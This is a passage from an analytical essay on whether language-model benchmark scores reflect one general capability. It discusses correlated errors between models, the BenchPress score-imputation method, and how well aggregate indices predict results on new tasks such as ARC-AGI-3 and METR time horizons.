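This measure equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 5 if five components share it equally. He writes that it rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. But the eigenvalues he reports for all 19 models with complete scores give 1.24, and he reports 1.23 elsewhere. The 1.9 may come from an earlier version of the data.

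The other sign is that the general factor rotates by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 enters the sample. The factor hardly changed, though Krakauer calls this the most consequential result. The weights before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the factor by a similar 5.6 degrees, so the rotation mostly reflects one unusual model.

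He also reads the correlations left after removing the general factor as trade-offs, in which a model gains in code but loses in knowledge. On the five benchmarks, these correlations average −0.24, and the arithmetic alone would give −0.25, as explained earlier. With four benchmarks it would give −0.33, so it is not surprising that four of the six pairs were negative in both middle periods.

Individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. After Krakauer removed the general factor, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.74 in the second period and −0.77 in the third. This may reflect a lasting difference in skills, or it may arise because GSM8K is much easier, so strong models reach its ceiling while their GPQA scores are still rising.

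More recent data are still consistent with a general factor. In results from July 2026, *One Capability or Many?* finds that every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated across 421 models. Its four economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. But this sample also covers models of very different strength, so it can't show whether agreement among the leading models has weakened.

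### Do developers' profiles differ more?

Comparing correlations within and between developers shows their profiles more directly. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. Within each developer that has at least four models, the correlation is above 0.87. We would expect this if each developer had its own balance between programming and science and improved both together, because each developer's models would then lie close to a separate line.

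Even if the two skills were unrelated, four models from one developer would reach a correlation of 0.87 about one time in 15, so any single developer's figure is weak evidence. Amin's data also include only five models from before 2025, too few to tell whether the differences between developers have grown.

The Claude models' shortfall in mathematics, one of the best-documented differences, may be shrinking. But open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may be further behind closed ones than their scores indicate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more heavily for benchmarks, which would inflate those scores.

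### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Studies of individual answers suggest that models are also alike in the mistakes they make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
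|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection.

More accurate models made more similar errors. In a regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74%. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 7 points, having the same base architecture added another 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5.

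Random choice is too low a baseline, however, because models pick some wrong options more often than others. Suppose every model that fails a question picks the most popular wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. Two models choosing independently would then pick the same wrong option 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of the time. This matches the HELM result, although the only link between these models is that each is most likely to pick the same wrong option.

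Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also counts agreement on right answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. For two models with average probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the right answer, on questions with m options, they calculate

chance agreement: c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

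similarity: κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. If two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, the agreement expected from independent models, c, is 0.653. If the two models agree on 75% of the questions, κ is 0.28.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, especially among models tuned to follow instructions. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' study compare weaker models with stronger ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing older models with newer ones.

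### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and two models each solve all of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Each has an accuracy of 80%, as before. Even if their successes on the hard questions are independent, they agree on about 76% of all questions and have a κ of 0.25.

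*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) therefore reanalysed the same kinds of data with item response theory. Its statistical model gives every answer option its own difficulty, so it can account for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

This does not show that the models fail independently. If all models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it look difficult, and the formula attributes the failures to that difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with OpenAI's models, which appeared unrelated when analysed on their own but similar once the researchers added models from other developers. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming a direct link between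 the AI models.

Some similarity remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two abilities, the models formed two clusters. These matched the models' developers and families more closely than their strengths in particular subjects.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether models tend to get certain questions right or wrong together, as they should if those questions require the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one very small model. What remained was barely significant and depended partly on two pairs of nearly identical models. But with only 24 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate pattern.

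Faulty answer keys make models look more alike than they are, especially strong models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes at least three quarters of the recorded errors on eight benchmarks to wrong labels or bad questions, and less than half on six others. Suppose 20 questions have a wrong key and two models both give the true answer to all of them. If both models also miss 300 other questions and choose the same wrong option on 40% of those, the faulty keys raise their agreement on recorded errors from 40% to 44%. If the models are much stronger and both miss only 20 other questions, agreement rises from 40% to 70%.

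Researchers have found likely cases of this in recent tests. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer to a GPQA question. On one question, all four models tested chose D, although the answer key listed B. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only one of 15 models was marked right on a tax question that had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)".

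One study seems to contradict the trend towards similar errors. On the questions with misleading numbers described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that weaker open models failed the most similar sets of questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. They measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of questions both failed by the number at least one failed. This ratio depends heavily on accuracy. If two unrelated models each fail 80% of the questions, their expected overlap is 0.67, but if one fails only 45%, it drops to 0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the fewest questions, so it would look distinctive even if its errors weren't unusual.

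### Questions that every model fails

Similarity between pairs of models does not determine how often all models fail the same question. Suppose three models each fail half the questions, and the errors of any two are unrelated. The share of questions that all three fail could be zero or a quarter, depending on how the third model's errors relate to those of the other two together.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the questions that every model failed. His company preprint covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A one-factor statistical model that matched the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1%. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five.

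Some of the mathematics failures may be grading errors. The best model solved only 83.6% of the problems, which is low for a leading model on that benchmark. An automatic grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format can mark every model wrong on the same problem. An earlier version of Chen's grader got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points.

Question format also affects whether shared failures show up. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When he removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model failed the same ten. Shared failures are almost impossible to detect with multiple choice and so many models. Even if all 52 were guessing among four options, the chance that none would be right is about one in three million. Only 15 models took the Colombian benchmark,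 and all of them failed the same five of its 305 multiple-choice questions.

In a smaller sample of 15 models, errors correlated only slightly more within a family than between families, so most of the similarity is shared across developers. The correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro.

Models also make similar errors in tasks without multiple-choice answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, where 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. But surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, if every event were a coin toss and two models' forecasts varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their errors would correlate at 0.92.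 The comparison with people is therefore informative only if the questions were as unpredictable for them as for the models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that systems from different vendors made similar errors when grading written work, even with each vendor's more expensive models. Similar training could explain this, but so could unclear grading rules or disagreement between the human graders.

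### Two leading models compared

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, agree to a fair extent on which tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are hard, but they seem to have different strengths even within this one subject. Their scores on individual tasks correlate at only 0.42, though part of the disagreement is due to chance. If every attempt either passes or fails and the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scores based on five attempts have a reliability of 0.71. Correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.59.

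The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps to judge gaps between models on whole benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 167. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where both models score about half, a competitor with an ECI of 165 would have a predicted score 5 points lower. Under Epoch AI's usual assumption, each model's score differs from its prediction with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the gap between the two models would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The weaker model would score higher on more than a third of such benchmarks.

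Epoch AI points out that gaps on nearly solved benchmarks are much less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. With the same slope of 0.1, the predicted score for a competitor with an ECI of 165 would be only about 0.4 points lower. Such a small gap would not show that the two models were equally good at mathematics.

### How shared errors and specialisation fit together

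Suppose two leading models take a programming test and a mathematics test with 500 items each.

| Result | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 340 | 360 |
| Only model A succeeds | 55 | 5 |
| Only model B succeeds | 5 | 35 |
| Both models fail | 100 | 100 |

Model A scores 10 points higher than model B in programming, and model B scores 6 points higher in mathematics. Their errors still correlate at 0.73, because most of the items that one model fails are also failed by the other. They share errors on 200 hard items and differ in skill on the 100 items that only one of them can solve.

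General progress can make models' errors look more alike even if the models don't become more similar in any other way. Suppose every model fails the same 50 of 1,000 items, because those items are very hard or have wrong answer keys. Two early models also each fail 300 of the other 950 items, independently, and their errors correlate at 0.10. Two later models each fail only 50 of the other 950, also independently, but their errors correlate at 0.47 because the 50 shared failures are now half of each model's total instead of a seventh. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so this probably doesn't fully explain their trend.

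The same progress can make benchmark rankings agree less. When the leading models reach nearly the same general level, their order on each benchmark depends mainly on their particular strengths and on luck. Rankings can therefore diverge while the models' errors become more similar, even if developers specialise no more than before.

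## Do aggregate scores predict performance on new kinds of task?

Someone choosing a model for a task that no benchmark covers may want to know which model will do better, and also how well any of them will do. An aggregate score helps much more with the first question than the second. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the model with the higher capability has the higher predicted score at any level of difficulty. The predicted score itself depends on the difficulty, which nobody knows until some models have taken the test. With a slope of 0.1, two models would have these predicted scores:

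| Difficulty of the new task | Model with an ECI of 150 | Model with an ECI of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 88% |
| 170 | 12% | 27% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

A model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another only imperfectly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of that size means that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 75% of the time.

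### Filling the gaps in a table of known benchmarks

Predictions of a model's score on a benchmark are most accurate when other models' scores on it are already available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, from competition mathematics to web search. They found scores for only 2,604 (23.3%) of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest.

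BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and standardises the results within each benchmark. It then predicts the standardised score of model m on benchmark b as

a_m + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

Here a is the average of the model's known standardised benchmark scores. Each model also has two unknown numbers, u, and each benchmark has two unknown numbers, v. The program starts from random values. It finds the u that best reproduce the known scores for the current v, then finds the best v for those u, and repeats both steps. A penalty on large values keeps a model with few scores from getting extreme numbers. BenchPress averages ten such runs and converts the results back into percentages.

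Suppose a model has an average of a = 1 and u = (0.5, 0.4). A programming benchmark has v = (0.2, 1) and a mathematics benchmark has v = (0.2, −1). The predicted score, a + u·v, is 1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 for programming and 1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 for mathematics. If the converted scores on both benchmarks have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these predictions correspond to 82% and 67%. The model's average alone would give 73% on both.

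Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, although their formula also uses a third, the model's average. A simpler method of filling in missing scores, which doesn't use that average, also predicted hidden scores best with two factors. In complete blocks of the table, two components accounted for more than 90% of the variance, but the block with the most benchmarks (13) contains only six models.

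The first component of the completed table is a general factor, on which all 133 benchmarks load with the same sign. The second component has long-document and programming tests at one end, and web search and recent mathematics contests at the other. Four of the five models that score highest on it are Claude models, which also score high on Claudiness. However, agent benchmarks were at the Claude end of Claudiness, whereas some are at the opposite end from Claude on this component. The tests at the two ends also differ in age, which may explain part of the contrast.

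### How accurate the estimates are

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.63 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave a median error of 10 to 11 points, and adjusting that average for the model's overall strength reduced it to about 8. This adjustment was cruder than a fitted general factor, so the second factor explains only part of the further drop from 8 to 4.63. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.43 points.

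The median error is a poor guide to large misses. Prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the actual score 90% of the time. BenchPress was better at ordering models. It put 83.8% of pairs in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose actual scores differed by at least five points, though in some pairs one of the two scores was already known. The models it predicted would be in the top tenth on a benchmark typically included 72% of those that actually were.

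A stricter test covered 27 models, predicting each one only from models released earlier and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the known scores as predictions with no error, so the 2.57 figure is too low, and the 4.83 figure is too low by less. The median model in this test has 34 scores, so revealing ten makes about 29% of its errors zero. Grok 3 Beta, which has only 21 scores, had a median error of half a point with ten known. The three models with 65 or more scores are less affected, and their errors with ten known were between 4.2 and 5.7 points.

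GPT-5.5 predicted benchmark scores about as well as BenchPress from the same kind of information. It was given the scores of five similar models, and its median error was 4.70 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden and 3.50 when they were shown. The names may have allowed it to use information from its training about what each benchmark tests, or to recall some published scores it had memorized.

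### Where BenchPress fails

BenchPress is less accurate on benchmarks with widely spread scores, few results or no close match among the other benchmarks. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has a correlation of −0.79 with its closest match, so models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. BenchPress is also less accurate for models that are weak, lack reasoning training or have no similar model in the table. Its error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times its error for the easiest.

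Hiding all the other benchmarks in the target's category did not significantly increase BenchPress's prediction error. This supports a general factor, since BenchPress could predict a mathematics score, for example, without other mathematics scores. Hiding benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more did increase the error. Some of these high correlations may be due to chance, because many pairs of benchmarks have few models in common. If 100 unrelated benchmarks each had five models in common with the target, the highest correlation would exceed 0.95 about half the time.

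The main limitation of BenchPress is that it predicts scores only on benchmarks that already have results from other models, at least eight for each benchmark. A new benchmark has no average, spread or values of v, so the formula cannot give a score. In the test with 27 later models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any hidden score that the method could not predict. The forecasts by Ruan and colleagues likewise needed weaker models' results on the target task. ADeLe can predict success on items from a new benchmark because it rates the demands of each item instead of using other models' results on that benchmark.

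### ARC-AGI-3 as a prediction test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose earlier puzzles are among the benchmarks in the ECI. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50% (the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, April revision). The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

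The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger than the usual pace of general progress would suggest. The highest ECI increases by about 14 points a year, or 7 in six months. With the slope of 0.21 that Epoch AI estimates for the original ARC-AGI, 7 points would raise a score of 0.50% to only about 2%, and reaching 62.7% would take about 28 points. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise far more steeply with general capability than scores on the original do, or the models improved at such games for other reasons. Developers had several months to work on this kind of task, so it was more familiar by September than at launch.

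The ranking agrees better with the ECI, on which GPT-6 Astra also had the highest value in September. But the best scores at three successive dates would agree with any measure that rises over time, including the release date. ARC-AGI-3 scores at launch were also so close to zero that they could barely rank models. The March version of the foundation's paper put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, and the April revision put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. A better test would compare models from the same few months, after scores had moved away from zero.

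A model's score also depends on the software around it. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for all developers. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts, so a single general score for the model cannot predict both results.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

A task can also be unfamiliar only in its form. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five languages designed to be awkward. One of these, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompts included documentation for each language, and a program had to pass six tests to count as a solution.

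The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any other language, solving nine of the 80 (11.2%) in Befunge-98, which arranges its instructions on a grid. It could revise its programs after seeing their output, but all nine problems it solved were from the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points. A perfect score in Python therefore poorly predicted how well a model would apply the same algorithms in an unfamiliar language.

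The drop probably reflects the difficulty of the languages as well as models' lack of familiarity with them, because these languages are hard to write in even for someone who knows them. Sharma and Chopra use the number of public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how much of each language models saw in training. By that count, Befunge-98 (86 projects) is rarer than Whitespace (125), but models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

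Success was too rare for a precise ranking. With feedback from running their programs, the models solved the following numbers of problems across the five languages, out of 400:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 |
| o4-mini | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third on BenchPress's general component, while the much older o4-mini is not in the top five. The two-problem gap between them could easily be due to chance. When each model instead had eight attempts without feedback, Kimi K2.5 moved ahead of Qwen3-235B. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer models may not do as badly, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen.

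### Neuropsychological tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three tests psychologists use with people. In the first, a model completes a grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes it has already checked. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule it must infer, which changes without warning.

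The paper's analysis of 156 models found a single factor in standard benchmarks, and its new tests can be used to check how far that factor extends. Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, because the sample is so small, but even a correlation of 0.50 would mean that models with higher standard scores tended to do better on the new tests.

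The pattern grids were an exception when models saw them as images. Scores on that version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks, though the interval is again wide, about −0.57 to 0.68. The same scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had results on both. These correlations could reflect a separate visual ability, as the paper suggests, or chance in a small sample.

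Performance depended heavily on how the researchers presented each test. On one image version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on another image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs. People got 81% of the pattern grids right as images and about 44% as text, while models generally did better with text. A person's score on one version would therefore be a misleading guide to a model's score on the other.

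The tests are also less novel than the games in ARC-AGI-3. Psychologists have used versions of them for decades, and the image grids come from a public dataset. Developers may have trained models on similar puzzles without targeting these tests.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons provide a separate check on the ECI, which did not use METR's results when it began, as Epoch AI explained at the time. But the tasks behind them all involve software, including machine-learning research, programming and operating a computer, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The ECI already includes programming benchmarks, so predicting time horizons tests it on a new measure more than on a new kind of work.

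Ho and colleagues' capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. The news site Aigazine reports that a later fit by Epoch AI accounted for 92%. Even with the 92% fit, errors can be large when measured in hours. METR's table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) runs from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a range of about 6.5 doublings. If models were evenly spaced across those doublings, the typical error would be about half a doubling. When the forecast was 4 hours, the actual time horizon would often be anywhere from about 2.8 to 5.8 hours.

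The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 was further off. Aigazine reports it as 2.6 hours, about half the 5.3 hours in METR's table. METR later corrected a fault that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter, but even the largest correction would leave Opus 4.5 at about 4.3 hours.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which also includes results from internal tests. The blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that this version accounted for more than 99% of the variation in time horizons and used it to forecast a time horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. A fit this close is easier to get within one developer's models, because both measures rise from one release to the next and there are no differences between developers to weaken the fit. The forecast is hard to check because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current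 tasks.

Forecasts of this kind depend on which tests the index contains. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25, which also slightly changed the index values of earlier models. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* therefore refits the relation between index values and time horizons.

### Paid remote work

Paid work differs more from ordinary benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether a client who had hired a professional would accept the AI's result.

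When the index began, AI agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, according to the data company Scale AI, one of its two creators. That is six of 240, a far lower rate than the same generation of models achieved on most academic tests. With so few successes, a ranking based on a difference of one or two projects would mean little. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more of the projects, so the ranking should become more informative.

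The ECI's ability to predict scores on the Remote Labor Index is much less clear than its relation to time horizons. The best indirect evidence comes from *One Capability or Many?*, which finds that economic benchmarks correlate with academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. General scores should therefore help rank models on work-like tasks, but they do not show what share of projects a model could complete. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. They add that the tasks are more self-contained than whole jobs, so even a high score would not show that a model could replace a worker.

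### Benchmarks chosen because models fail them

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suspects that new benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them. If he is right, the well-known ones are not a random sample of new tasks. Suppose researchers invent 100 unusual tests, and a leading model's scores on them average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If only the ten tests with the lowest scores become well known, the model's average on those will be about 25%.

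Choosing items that one model failed can also distort the ranking. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of solving every item, and a researcher keeps only the items that the first model failed in one run. The first model's recorded score on these items is zero, while the second would solve about 70% of them. The first would also solve about 70% if it tried again, so the apparent difference comes entirely from how the researcher chose the items. In practice some items are harder than others, so the first model would improve less on a second try, but the bias would remain.

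Measuring generality on popular benchmarks, as BenchPress does, probably overestimates it, whereas tests designed to expose failures probably underestimate it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 316 benchmarks and kept 133, after merging variants and removing those with too few results. The remaining benchmarks are popular, and developers supplied many of the scores themselves (about four fifths according to one part of the paper, about half according to another). Companies are more likely to report results on tests they have worked on, so scores on those tests probably rise together more than scores on randomly chosen tasks would.

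### Burnham's proposed test

Burnham proposed distinguishing the "deep" world from the "contingent" one by checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlate with general capability. It is unclear whether anyone has run this full test. NeuroCognition measured the correlation with general capability, but used well-known kinds of test. EsoLang-Bench used languages that developers have little reason to train models on, but hardly any model solved enough problems to be ranked. ARC-AGI-3 was unusual at launch, but scores at that time were also too close to zero to rank models.

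A full test would need a task that researchers choose before seeing how any model does on it, and keep private until all the models have taken it. The task should be easy enough for weaker models to solve some items and hard enough for the strongest to miss some. The models should have been released within a short period, because differences in release date alone can produce a correlation between aggregate scores and performance on the new task.

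The test would also need enough models to give a precise estimate. If ten models gave a correlation of 0.7 between the new task and the ECI, the 95% interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, a range compatible with almost no generality or a great deal. With 40 models, it would run from about 0.50 to 0.83. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with several unrelated tasks, because a single task might resemble something in the training data.
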